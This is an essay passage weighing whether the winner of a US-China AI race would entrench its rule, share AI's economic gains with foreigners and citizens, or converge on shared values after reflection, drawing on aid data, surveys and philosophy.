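The data on past autocracies all come from rulers who depended on human beings. A common explanation for the spread of democracy is that governments needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and so had to bargain with them. If AI did the work and the fighting, citizens would have much less to bargain with, in Beijing and in Washington. The record since 1946 would then be a poor basis for prediction, and would overstate the chance that the winning regime loosens its rule.

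Democracy's record is also short. *Is Democracy a Fad?* points out that the spread of democracy is a two-century trend, and that trends lasting centuries have often reversed. For example, Egyptians mummified their dead for about three thousand years, and then nearly all became Christian. Dictatorship has been the normal form of government for almost all of recorded history. Someone extrapolating from the last 80 years will expect autocracies to fall, but the last 5,000 years give reason to expect them to last, or at least to be replaced by other autocracies.

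These disagreements about the reference class are the hardest to settle, because two forecasters could agree on every fact about 1946 to 2010 and still differ about whether those facts apply. But they might agree on what evidence should change their forecasts. If protests, defections and coups declined more in the autocracies that adopted AI fastest than in other autocracies, the old failure rates would be too high. Researchers could start that comparison now. Repeating the Chinese study with newer AI would also help, but that depends on Beijing continuing to publish its contracts.

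Some events before 2030 will provide evidence. The Communist Party is due to hold its next congress in 2027, when Xi will be 74, and he has named no successor. Handing real power to someone he didn't control would be a sacrifice and hard to fake, so it would be evidence against entrenchment. A fourth term would be only weak evidence of entrenchment, because almost everyone expects it. The United States has a presidential election in 2028, and the Constitution bars Trump from being elected to a third term. That election will test whether the losing side gives up power, including its control of the government's AI.

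Promises and reforms that are easy to make are weaker evidence that a regime would loosen its rule. Either government could announce that its AI will obey the law, and Beijing could ease censorship for a year to impress foreigners. Stronger evidence would be an AI for the police or army that refused unlawful orders, with inspectors outside the leader's control able to confirm it. Neither country has offered this.

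People who disagree would also have to decide beforehand what each event would mean. Fewer arrests for political speech or looser censorship wouldn't distinguish a forecast of liberalization from one of entrenchment, because Anna and Ben could read either change in opposite ways. A change that could cost the Party its power would distinguish them, such as letting independent candidates win seats in a legislature that could reject the budget. But none of these events could show what the regime would do after victory, when the foreign rivals who might have pushed it towards such a change had lost their influence.

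## Whether the winner would share the gains

A regime could hold power for centuries and still make the rest of the world much richer. Someone like Clara, who cares mainly that people live decently, would give that wealth more weight than elections.

Predicting that the winner would share its gains at home is different from predicting that it would share them abroad. Qatar passes its gas wealth on to its citizens but much less to the foreign workers who make up most of its population. A winner could also share its wealth, the technology itself, or a say in how others use it, without sharing all three. For example, a foreign government might receive a generous payment every year but have no influence over the AI that generated the money.

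### What 1% would buy

China's economy produces roughly $20 trillion a year. If AI made it a hundred times larger and the government gave 1% of the output to foreigners, the gift would equal everything China produces now. The 7 billion people outside China would each get about $2,900 a year, roughly India's present output per person, and the average Chinese person would still have about $1.4 million a year.

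Giving away the 1% wouldn't take much goodwill. Economists often assume that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the income. People outside China now produce about $14,000 each on average, and the gift would raise that to about $17,000. An extra dollar would then be worth about 84 times as much to them as to a Chinese person with $1.4 million, so a government would choose to give the full 1% if it valued a foreigner's welfare at just 1.2% of a citizen's. With the same values, it would give the average foreigner nothing today, because average incomes inside and outside China are about equal. China's low giving today is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how little it would give if it won and became rich.

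But the United States already produces roughly a hundred times as much per person as the world's poorest countries, and its government gives away far less than 1% of national income. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts American aid at $29.0 billion, about 0.1% of national income. *Chasing China* (Parks, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that China's new aid commitments fell to $1.9 billion in 2023, about 0.01% of output. The two sources count aid somewhat differently, but the gap between the countries is too large for that to matter much. The table applies present rates of giving to the enlarged economy.

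| Share given away | Who gives about that much now | Yearly gift to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Norway | $2,900 |
| 0.7% | Nobody in particular (it is the UN's target, which four donors beat in 2025) | $2,000 |
| 0.26% | The OECD's main group of donors, taken together | $740 |
| 0.1% | United States | $290 |
| 0.01% | China, in 2023 | $30 |

Even the bottom row comes to $200 billion a year, more than the $174 billion that the OECD's donor group together gave in 2025. So slight generosity could matter a great deal, and the difference between slight and very slight generosity is also large.

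How much sharing the gains matters depends on who is judging. An extra $2,900 a year is unlikely to change a well-paid American's mind about racing, but it would more than double the income of an average person in Cameroon, which produces less than $2,000 per person. Neither the United States nor China is that person's own country, so the amount each would share might decide which winner they preferred.

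### Reasons to doubt the gift

Donors attach conditions to aid. In 1990 Yemen voted against the UN resolution that authorized war with Iraq, and the United States stopped aid to Yemen within days. In 2023 Honduras switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing after Taiwan declined to increase its aid. Amodei's 2024 strategy would make liberalization a condition of sharing in AI's economic benefits, and a Chinese winner might ask for silence about Xinjiang. Some people would accept $2,900 on those terms and others would call it a bribe, because their values differ.

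A gift can also make its recipients dependent. The illustration assumes that outsiders keep earning what they earn now, but a country with an economy that large could undersell their farms and factories. If their incomes fell from $14,000 to $4,000, the gift would leave them poorer than before and unable to refuse the giver's demands. The closure of USAID, the American aid agency, is a small example. The Trump administration canceled 83% of the agency's programs within weeks of taking office in 2025, and clinics in countries such as Kenya ran short of the medicines it had supplied.

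Nobody can enforce a state's promise to give. In 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted a target for rich countries to spend 0.7% of their national income on foreign aid. After 55 years, only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceed it. The United States never accepted the target.

The most serious objection is that a secure winner has no need to please anyone. Under the Marshall Plan, which helped rebuild Western Europe after 1948, the United States gave away a little over 1% of its output a year, the rate used in the illustration. It was by far the richest country in the world, but it was competing with the Soviet Union for Europe's loyalty. After the Soviet Union collapsed, rich donors' aid fell from about 0.33% of their national income in 1992 to 0.22% in 1997. Tight budgets explain part of the fall, but the timing suggests that rivalry had kept aid higher. Norway is evidence against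 the objection, since it gives 1.03% and has little hope of dominating anyone.

### Lending and giving abroad

Between 2000 and 2023, Chinese state bodies provided $2.2 trillion in loans and grants abroad, lending $35 for every dollar they gave. These figures come from Parks and his colleagues at AidData, an American research group that spent three years tracing more than 30,000 projects. The United States was the largest borrower, with more than $200 billion, which means much of the money had nothing to do with helping the poor.

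The terms have also become harder. In 2000 about 22% of Chinese money was cheap enough to qualify as aid, and by 2023 only 1% was. Parks and colleagues conclude that Beijing isn't trying to look charitable but wants to be a creditor whom "no one can afford to alienate or antagonize". Still, a poor country that needs a railway may prefer a loan at market rates to no loan. China provides $1.50 in loans and grants to developing countries for every dollar the United States provides.

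China gave a smaller share of its money as it grew richer, which counts against the hope that AI wealth would make it generous. The American record is no more reassuring, because past aid did not predict later aid well. The United States was the largest donor in 56 of the 66 years to 2025, but in 2025 it cut its aid by 56.9%, although its economy was growing and it could afford the earlier level. That cut made up three quarters of the total fall in aid, and DW, the German broadcaster, reports that the country is now the least generous of the 34 donors relative to its economy.

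### Private giving

People who think Americans are more generous than Chinese people sometimes cite a comparison that puts charitable giving at 0.03% of GDP in China and 1.44% in the United States. Both figures come from the Charities Aid Foundation's *Gross Domestic Philanthropy* (2016), which ranked the United States first among 24 countries and China tied for last with Mexico. The figures cover gifts from individuals, but not legacies or giving by companies and governments. The Chinese figure uses national statistics for 2013, and the American one uses tax returns for 2014.

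Counting only donations from individuals makes China look less generous than it is. Bain's *Individual philanthropy lags in India and China*, a short undated note from the consulting firm, puts individuals' share of charitable giving at only about a tenth in China and nearly three quarters in the United States. It puts total giving at 0.1% of GDP in China and 2.2% in the United States. Relative to GDP, total American giving is therefore 22 times as large as China's, compared with 48 times when only individuals are counted.

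The foundation made an error in the other direction by adjusting each country's GDP in 2005 dollars for American inflation, which gave China an economy of $6.4 trillion in 2013. At that year's exchange rate the economy was about $9.6 trillion, so the Chinese figure should be nearer 0.02%, and none of these corrections closes the gap.

The larger problem is that the comparison covers all giving, and very little of that goes to foreigners. About a third of American donations in 2014 went to religious groups and only about 4%, or less than 0.1% of GDP, to international causes. Private money is also a small part of foreign aid worldwide. According to Sweden's Expert Group for Aid Studies, EBA (2026), governments spent $230 billion on aid in 2023 and private foundations spent $11 billion. Whether foreigners received anything from a winner would therefore depend mostly on its government.

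### Sharing at home

China's government has promised "common prosperity", but it redistributes less than the US government does. China's personal income tax raises only about 1% of GDP, while American income taxes raise roughly 10%, and China's minimum rural pension is about $20 a month. China has nevertheless lifted some 800 million people out of extreme poverty since 1978. Most of them escaped it through economic growth, which reached most Chinese workers through their wages. If AI did the work, the government would have to build a much larger welfare system to share the gains.

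If China won, its government would have the power to share the gains. In 2021, after the Communist Party began its campaign for common prosperity, the technology companies Tencent and Alibaba each pledged about $15 billion to social causes. An American president couldn't extract such sums from AI companies without Congress, which the companies could lobby. But Chinese citizens couldn't vote out a government that refused to share the gains, as Americans could.

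American generosity can be brief at home too. Congress expanded payments to parents in 2021, and child poverty fell to 5.2%. Congress then let the expansion lapse, and the rate rose to 12.4% the next year. Alaska is a better precedent for sharing a windfall. It has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, though people outside the state receive nothing from it.

### Sharing the technology, or a say in it

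By one measure, China shares AI more freely than the United States. The best model that anyone can download is Chinese, while most of the strongest American models are available only on their makers' terms. A company can't take back a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once people have copied them. Open release is therefore one of the few ways to share that don't depend on the company's continued goodwill, though it also gives the model to people who would misuse it. A country without enough chips to run the model gains much less from it.

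A company that is behind in AI has a commercial reason to give its models away, because free models win users who would otherwise pay a competitor. Its openness is therefore weak evidence of what a winner would do. How China and the United States treat the technologies in which they lead is better evidence, and both restrict access to some of them. China processes about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics, and in December 2023 it banned exports of the processing technology. The United States leads in AI chips and restricts their sale. In January 2025 it proposed limiting sales even to friendly countries such as Poland and India, though the Trump administration withdrew the proposal that May.

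Covid-19 vaccines are a more hopeful case. The United States gave away more than 600 million doses, though it secured enough for its own people first. China supplied well over a billion doses to other countries and sold most of them.

Both governments now have programs for spreading AI abroad. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement promises "joint contribution for shared benefit", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the project as an attempt to shape the rules for AI outside the United Nations system. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, nonetheless attended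 the launch and said that every nation "needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

China's material offer so far is small. Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. If China divided them evenly among about 130 countries, each would get seven or eight a year. Xi also contrasted a "symphony" of cooperation with a solo by one country, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), which discusses his speech alongside the American limits on selling chips to China. Those limits give China an interest in praising openness.

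The American program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, helps companies sell packages of American chips, models and applications abroad, with government financing. One of its stated aims is to make other countries less dependent on the technology of America's adversaries. Buyers get no say in how the companies develop the technology.

The United States and China have each given other countries seats in an international financial institution while keeping a veto over major decisions. The United States holds about 16.5% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, where major decisions need 85%. China holds about 26.5% in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it founded in 2016, and major decisions there need 75%.

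### Ordinary people and their governments

The best evidence on whether Chinese and American people differ in generosity to outsiders comes from *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025). Interviewers asked some 64,000 people in 60 countries to divide an imaginary $1,000 between two people with the same standard of living, one closer to the respondent, such as a friend or compatriot, and the other a stranger or foreigner. Chinese respondents gave the more distant person about 26% on average, which was the lowest share along with the Indian and Israeli averages. Ethiopians gave the most, at 46%, and Americans ranked nineteenth.

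The survey measures how people would divide a gift, not how much they would give, because respondents could not keep any of the money. Nationality also predicted individuals' answers poorly, accounting for only 8.4% of the variation. India, a democracy, had nearly the same average as China.

Under the earlier assumption about the value of a dollar, someone who gives 26% to the more distant person values that person about a third as much as the closer one. That is about 30 times as much regard as would justify a 1% gift to foreigners. The average mixes questions about strangers at home and abroad, and people give away imaginary money more easily than real money, but the gap is wide enough that Chinese public opinion is probably not the main obstacle. A government that doesn't have to follow its public could be much less generous than the people it rules. Elections don't guarantee that policy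 matches public opinion either. In a 2010 poll, Americans typically guessed that foreign aid took a quarter of the federal budget and said that a tenth would be right, when the true share was about 1%.

Cappelen and colleagues also found that richer people, and people in richer countries, were slightly less willing to share with distant strangers, so wealth from AI might not make a population more generous. People who had lived longer under democracy were more willing. This held when the researchers compared age groups within a country, and also immigrants in the same country who came from more and less democratic ones. If democracy is the cause, an entrenched undemocratic regime would produce a less generous public over time. However, the researchers reversed the answers of about 7% of respondents who seemed to have misunderstood the question, and without that correction the link with democracy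 is not statistically significant.

### Promises made before the win

The best-known proposal for a binding promise to share AI's gains applies to companies. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues suggest that AI companies commit now to donating part of any enormous future profits. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the clause as a middle way between taxes and voluntary giving. One advantage over most taxes is that the money could cross borders.

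A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes 1% of $2.41 trillion and 20% of $2.32 trillion, or $488 billion, nearly a tenth of its profits.

In the hundredfold economy, the clause would raise far more than the 1% gift. If one Chinese company earned $400 trillion in a world that produced $2,100 trillion, it would owe about $133 trillion, or $16,000 for every person alive.

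A company would pay almost nothing now to sign a promise to share a future windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues assume a 1% chance of such a windfall and calculate that the promise would cost a company $649 million in present value, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave that year. At the 10% discount rate they use, the cost comes out nearer $1 billion, still a modest sum for a large technology company. They suggest that companies might sign because the cost is low. The low cost also makes a signature weak evidence that a company would share its gains, because a company that planned to break its promise would pay nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the clause alone probably can't stop a company that deliberately ignores it.

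OpenAI's history supports the worry. In 2019 it limited its first investors' profits to 100 times what they had put in and assigned anything above that to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025, when a windfall looked much likelier, it replaced the limit with ordinary shares. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the company, a stake worth around $130 billion, so the public may still benefit greatly, but the nonprofit no longer has a claim to all profits above a limit.

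A state is harder to hold to a promise to share its gains than a company, because no court could make a victorious superpower pay. To make its promise believable, a government would have to hand something over in advance. It could put a tenth of the shares in its leading AI companies into a fund run by other countries, or build data centers abroad that the host governments controlled. A winner could still seize the shares or cut off the data centers, but taking back property that others already held would be more conspicuous than withholding a promised payment.

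### Signs before the race is decided

This prediction can be checked earlier than most, because aid budgets, loans and model releases all appear long before anyone wins. But they show how governments behave while they are still trying to impress rivals, and a winner might behave differently.

The prediction also depends heavily on which past cases are chosen. Countries that suddenly became wealthy are a better match than rich countries in general, but they differ widely in how much they give. Norway gives 1% of its income, while the Gulf oil states have given generously in some decades and much less in others. The OECD reports that in 2025 aid from the United Arab Emirates rose by 55.5% and aid from Kuwait fell by 20.3%. All of these are small countries that depend on stronger ones for protection. The Marshall Plan, the closest case in scale, ended after four years, which is a reason to doubt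 that a superpower would behave like Norway.

Training places, conferences and founding agreements require little sacrifice, so a government could offer them without intending to share the gains. Letting foreigners own part of a leading AI company would be much better evidence of that intention, as would a Chinese decision to export the rare-earth technology it now withholds. Neither government has offered a concession that large.

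People who disagree about whether the winner would share could decide now what evidence to watch for. If Chinese companies release their models only because they are behind, they should stop once one of those models is the best in the world, whereas companies committed to openness should keep releasing even their strongest model. The US aid budget after the 2028 election would be evidence of whether one administration is to blame for the aid cuts or Americans of both parties have lost interest in giving. If a new president had the votes in Congress and still left aid at 0.1% of national income, a loss of interest in both parties would be the more likely explanation.

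## Whether different values converge under reflection

A winner that kept its gains for itself might still share them a century later, if its leaders or their heirs came to believe that they should. People who fear a rival's victory usually predict that this would never happen. Others hope for convergence under reflection, meaning that people with different values would come to agree if they were well informed and reasoned carefully. If values do converge in this way, the heirs of the Chinese Communist Party and the American government would eventually want much the same things, and who won would matter much less in the long run.

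The heirs of both governments could agree after reflection and still be wrong. A Chinese win would then be worth as much as an American one, but only because both would have turned out badly.

Some people take the hope very far. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, reports that a surprising number of early readers thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating an excellent future. He would use superintelligence to work out what is truly valuable, and then pursue it. For this to happen, four things have to be true:

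1. The winners would choose to reflect on their values.
2. They would be free to do so.
3. Their reflection would lead them to the same values as other people's.
4. They would act on the result.

Suppose Anna values a Chinese win at 1 if all four are true and at 0.53, her original figure, if any is false. To reach the break-even point of 0.71, she must put the chance that all four are true at 38% or more, which takes about 79% at each step if she rates the steps equally. If she puts each step at 70%, the chance of all four is only 24%, so she values a Chinese win at 0.64 and still races.

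### Whether the winners would want to reflect

Forethought suspects that most people today would reject open-ended moral reflection as senseless, expect their own views to survive it, or see the person they would become as alien and undesirable. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and they ask these advisers how to achieve their aims but seldom whether those aims are wrong. A leader with superintelligent advisers could do the same. He might also rule out any reflection that could overturn a favorite belief, such as a religious doctrine or the priority of his own nation.

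The Chinese Communist Party has sometimes changed its mind. In 1981 it formally condemned the Cultural Revolution as a grave error for which Mao was mainly responsible, and it has allowed private business on a scale that would have shocked its founders. But it has never reconsidered its own right to rule, and under Xi Jinping it has campaigned against critical accounts of its history. American politicians also seldom seem to invite doubts about their deepest aims.

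A winner may be less likely to reflect on its values if its leaders are fanatics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay co-written by the researcher David Althaus, describes fanatics as people who are convinced they have found an infallible authority and so see doubt as a kind of evil. A Khmer Rouge slogan, for example, held that the organization could not make mistakes. A co-author says in the comments that rulers who merely want conquest would in principle be open to reflection and compromise. On that view, a cynical Party leadership would be more likely to reflect than a sincere but dogmatic one. Althaus expects fanaticism to matter more as AI brings abundance, because with fewer practical problems to argue about, more of people's disputes would be about final values.

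### Liberal institutions and moral progress

Many people think free societies are where moral progress happens. People who suffer a wrong can protest, critics can publish, and a government that ignores them can lose an election. British campaigners against the slave trade collected about 390,000 signatures in 1792, and Parliament banned the trade 15 years later. Taiwan shares much of its cultural heritage with mainland China, but it has free elections, and in 2019 it became the first place in Asia to legalize same-sex marriage. The comparison suggests the system of government matters more than Chinese culture, though it covers only one pair of societies.

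Autocracies have sometimes adopted moral reforms before the United States did. Tsar Alexander II freed Russia's serfs in 1861, four years before the United States abolished slavery after a civil war. China dropped the offense that police had used against gay men in 1997, and some American states had laws against gay sex until 2003. But a ruler can cancel a reform that never depended on public support. The Bolsheviks left the tsarist ban on gay sex out of their criminal code in 1922, and Stalin restored it in 1934.

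Forethought offers three explanations of the spread of liberal values that have little to do with careful reflection:

- It may be an accident of history, which would have gone differently if China had industrialized first or Germany had won the Second World War.
- Liberal values may suit industrial economies, in which case the trend could end once AI does the work.
- Countries may have conformed to avoid wars and make trade easier.

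People raised on modern values will also tend to see any movement towards those values as progress. The change may still have been progress, but these points weaken the case for expecting more of it.

Protest also helps only those who can protest. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, and democracies have done little to stop it. Forethought points out that people could one day design digital minds that never complain about their servitude. A free society might also fail to recognize that this is wrong.

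The case for liberal institutions is therefore stronger as a case against letting one person settle moral questions for everybody. Anyone who accepts it would predict that people under the winning regime could reflect if the regime allowed free debate, and not otherwise. The question of free debate applies to an American winner too, particularly if a few people controlled its AI. Citizens who reflected with the help of AI advisers would also depend on whoever had shaped those advisers' political views.

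### Three versions of the hope

The philosopher John Rawls gave the standard account of moral reflection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with judgments she is sure of, such as that slavery is unjust, and looks for general principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises whichever she trusts less, and continues until nothing needs changing. Rawls called this end point reflective equilibrium. He declined to ask whether two people would reach the same equilibrium.

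In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that lasting disagreement about religion and morality is the normal result of people reasoning under free institutions, and that only an oppressive state could keep a whole society loyal to one doctrine. If he was right, people who are free to reflect are less likely to agree, so anyone optimistic about liberal institutions has a reason to be less optimistic about convergence.

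Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) an AI that would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act on those predicted wishes where they agreed and hold back where they conflicted, so the plan needs only partial agreement between Chinese and American people. But the winner of the race would also have to be willing to build an AI that serves humanity's predicted wishes instead of the winner's present ones.

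The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of three rival moral theories support the same principles. The theories were Kant's ethics, contractualism (which forbids acts that break principles nobody could reasonably reject) and rule consequentialism (which favors the rules that make things go best). He compared their supporters to climbers on different sides of one mountain. He also believed that nearly all people who knew all the relevant facts and whose thinking was not distorted would have similar moral beliefs. He thought lasting disagreement among such people would be a reason to doubt that there were moral truths.

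All three theories come from European and American philosophy, so even if Parfit succeeded, he reconciled traditions that were already closely related. People can also agree about which acts are wrong and still disagree about what kind of future would be best.

### Why reflection might lead to different places

People today agree that health, wealth and some control over one's own life are good. Forethought thinks this agreement is weak evidence about where reflection would lead, because these things are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only getting what one wants matters can both support a new hospital. With superintelligence, the first might want to turn people into something like an endless state of bliss, a future the second would consider nearly worthless. Their disagreement grows with what they are able to do, just as two people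 walking in slightly different directions are close together after ten meters but far apart after a hundred miles.

The essay then argues that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are moral truths. If there are, everyone might discover them, but they would probably seem strange, and people might not care to follow them. If there aren't, nothing leads everyone to the same values. Even two people who came to believe that only pleasure matters would converge only if they also agreed on which experiences are the most pleasant, including kinds nobody has had yet.

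Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) describes a problem with the idea of ideal reflection. Carlsmith is attracted to the view that what is valuable for a person is what an ideal version of them would value. But an ideal version with full information might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and it might prefer intricate patterns of light to a field of happy puppies, for reasons it couldn't explain. Carlsmith can't tell whether such a being would have seen something precious or gone wrong.

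People disagree on whether strangeness should count against the result of reflection. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, that a great future has recognizably human values, with the view that it must be radically different from today.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns its readers into egoists without telling them anything false. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it. The altruist's ideal self can't settle the question, because whether that self is an egoist depends on whether it has read the novel. The order in which a person reads books and has experiences may also affect the result. Carlsmith accepts that many kinds of reflection might still converge on a good deal, since few people's ideal selves would want to fill the universe with helium.

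### How Anna and Clara could agree either way

Anna and Clara disagree about how bad it would be for a regime to entrench itself if most people under it lived decently. Suppose they try to settle this by rating, from 0 to 10, how sure they are of three judgments.

| Judgment | Whose view it supports | Anna | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| People should be able to remove their rulers | Anna's | 9 | 6 |
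| Contented people lose little by having no vote | Clara's | 5 | 5 |
| People should defer to leaders who have governed well | Clara's | 2 | 6 |

If Anna and Clara each adopt the view with more total confidence behind it, they still disagree. Anna keeps her view by 9 to 7, and Clara keeps hers by 11 to 6.

Anna might then say that deference is only a habit people learn as children, and that good reflection should discard it. Without the judgment about deference, Clara favors Anna's view by 6 to 5, so they agree. But Clara could reply that Anna also learned to value elections as a child. If they instead discard the judgment about removing rulers, Anna has no support left for her view, and they agree on Clara's.

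Given the risks used earlier, both women would race if they agreed on Anna's view and hold back if they agreed on Clara's. They can't work out which judgment to discard from facts about China or AI. Whether people would converge therefore depends partly on which kinds of reflection are good, which is a value judgment. Convergence becomes a matter of prediction again once someone describes the process, such as a year of discussion in which everybody hears the same arguments and no judgment is off limits.

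### Have values been moving together?

The World Values Survey has interviewed people around the world since 1981. By 2022, it had covered 76 countries at least twice, with 406,185 respondents. Forty of its questions about values appeared in every round, and the countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of them.

The gap grew most on questions about tolerance and obedience. The spread between countries on whether homosexuality is justifiable rose by 141%. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%, while among Pakistanis it rose from 32% to 49%.

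Growing richer has not made countries' values more alike overall. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Neighboring countries' values did become more alike over the same period, and the worldwide divergence slowed after about 2000.

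These figures count against the idea that trade, wealth and contact are enough to make values converge. They are weaker evidence against Parfit's hope, because the interviewers recorded what people already thought and didn't ask them to reconsider it. Convergence between the countries wouldn't have been good evidence for Parfit either, since agreement often comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under federal pressure, after its president announced a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

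### Support for eternal punishment

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a survey about a more extreme value, with 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The survey included the statement that if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever." Two other statements proposed a similar system without mentioning hell.

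To avoid counting careless answers, the researchers counted only people who agreed with a statement, chose "forever" as the right length of punishment for the worst people, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. Depending on the statement, about 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of American ones met all three criteria. Religion doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Respondents in mostly secular China answered more like those in Turkey and Saudi Arabia, while those in mostly Muslim Pakistan answered more like the British and Americans.

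The data are poor. The researchers kept only 1,084 of the 3,082 people after removing those who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave impossible birth years or badly contradicted themselves. Before filtering, a quarter of the Chinese respondents appeared to think that at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. Afterwards the figure was 10%. With so many careless answers, some probably remain. One of the researchers replies that people clicking at random would rarely meet the three-part test, and that the share who met it hardly changed when the excluded people were put back.

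The difference between China and the United States is also small for a survey of this size. If the 1,084 respondents were spread evenly across countries, each country had about 180, and a gap of five percentage points could easily arise by chance. The samples came from the internet and weren't representative, and the translations may have changed the meaning of the questions.

Taken at face value, the survey gives a slight reason to prefer an American win. But only a small minority in each country met the test, and whether those people held power would matter more than which country they came from. The survey also doesn't show how many people in that minority would change their minds after thinking about what eternal pain involves.

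### What happens when people deliberate

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, come closer to testing reflection. Researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then ask them the same questions again.

In 2005 officials in Zeguo, a township in eastern China, used a deliberative poll to choose among 30 building projects. They could afford less than a third of the total cost. About 235 randomly chosen residents deliberated for a day. Support for sewage treatment rose, support for several roads fell, and the local legislature adopted the residents' priorities. This shows that a local government in China can let ordinary people reflect and then act on the result. But the officials chose the subject, which was local building projects rather than whether the Party should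 rule.

In a larger American example, more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend in Texas in 2019 discussing more divisive subjects, such as immigration, health care and taxes. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats became less keen on some expensive programs. A comparison group that stayed at home changed much less.

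Both polls suggest that people with different opinions often move closer together when they learn more and listen to each other. But the participants were deciding about policies, so they may have corrected each other's factual beliefs without changing their values. Anna could persuade Ben this way because they differ only in their forecasts, but she would still disagree with Clara.

Philosophers have studied questions of value for decades and still disagree. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, most of them from English-speaking countries, about 37% favored virtue ethics, 32% favored theories based on duties and 31% favored judging acts by their consequences. Defenders of Parfit's claim that values would converge under reflection can reply that philosophers make their careers by disagreeing, and that a few decades of human thought is very little compared with what AI might make possible.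 Both replies are fair, but they also mean that no existing group of people can provide a good test of the claim.

### Acting on the result

People often don't do what they think is right. In 1773 Patrick Henry, later a leader of the American Revolution, wrote that he couldn't justify owning slaves but that living without them would be inconvenient, and he kept them. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and found that 60% of ethicists thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. The ethicists were only slightly less likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal.

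An optimist could say that AI would make doing the right thing require little sacrifice, just as a very rich winner would need little goodwill to give away 1% of its output. Forethought thinks this argument has some force but notes that billionaires don't behave this way yet. Their combined wealth of about $16 trillion would earn some $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit, since a ruler could always want another galaxy or another shrine to himself.

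Later rulers might also be unable to act on what they had learned, if the founders had locked their own aims into the AI that ran the country.

### If only some people agree

Forethought considers three possibilities: that hardly anyone would converge, that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs, and that at least a fairly large share of humans, aliens and AIs would converge. It finds the second less plausible than many people do, because ordinary human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same precise goal.

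The long-term fear of Chinese values depends on the prediction that, after reflection, Americans would converge with one another but not with Chinese people. If nobody converges, a future run by other Americans' heirs would also disappoint most Americans. If most people in both countries converge on the same values, the winner's nationality matters much less.

This argument applies mainly to people who want the best possible future. Someone like Clara, who would be satisfied if everybody lived decently, doesn't need agreement about exactly which experiences are best. The existing broad agreement about health and safety would almost be enough for her if the winner acted on it.

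People whose values never converge might also trade. Forethought gives the example of a world where most people want an ordinary utopia while a few want to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took the other galaxies within reach, both would get nearly everything they wanted. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survived, would on average be worth less than 1% of the best achievable one. Partly because of arguments like this, he now estimates 5–10%.

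Trade requires several parties with something to offer. If a handful of people controlled the winner's AI, nobody would bargain for most moral views. Bargaining can also go wrong if someone threatens to create suffering unless others meet their demands. So even without convergence, it would matter whether the winner spread power widely, and a difference between Chinese and American institutions could do more harm than a difference between the two peoples' values.

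### Testing each step before the decision

To be useful, evidence must arrive in time, rest on fair past cases, be hard to fake and have a meaning agreed in advance. The steps differ in how well their evidence meets these conditions.

| Step | Evidence before anyone wins | Past cases both sides might accept | A sign that is hard to fake | A test to agree on now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing to reflect | Some, from how leaders treat unwelcome advice | Governments that renounced a central doctrine | Giving up an aim that still benefits the leaders | Whether either government does this by a set date |
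| Being free to reflect | Some, but only while rivals are watching | Moral reforms in democracies and autocracies | Letting critics organize against the government itself | Whether citizens can publicly debate who should control AI |
| Converging | Some, from small experiments | None, because nobody has reflected with superintelligent help | Hard to find, since people can pretend to agree | Whether a joint deliberation narrows a gap in values |
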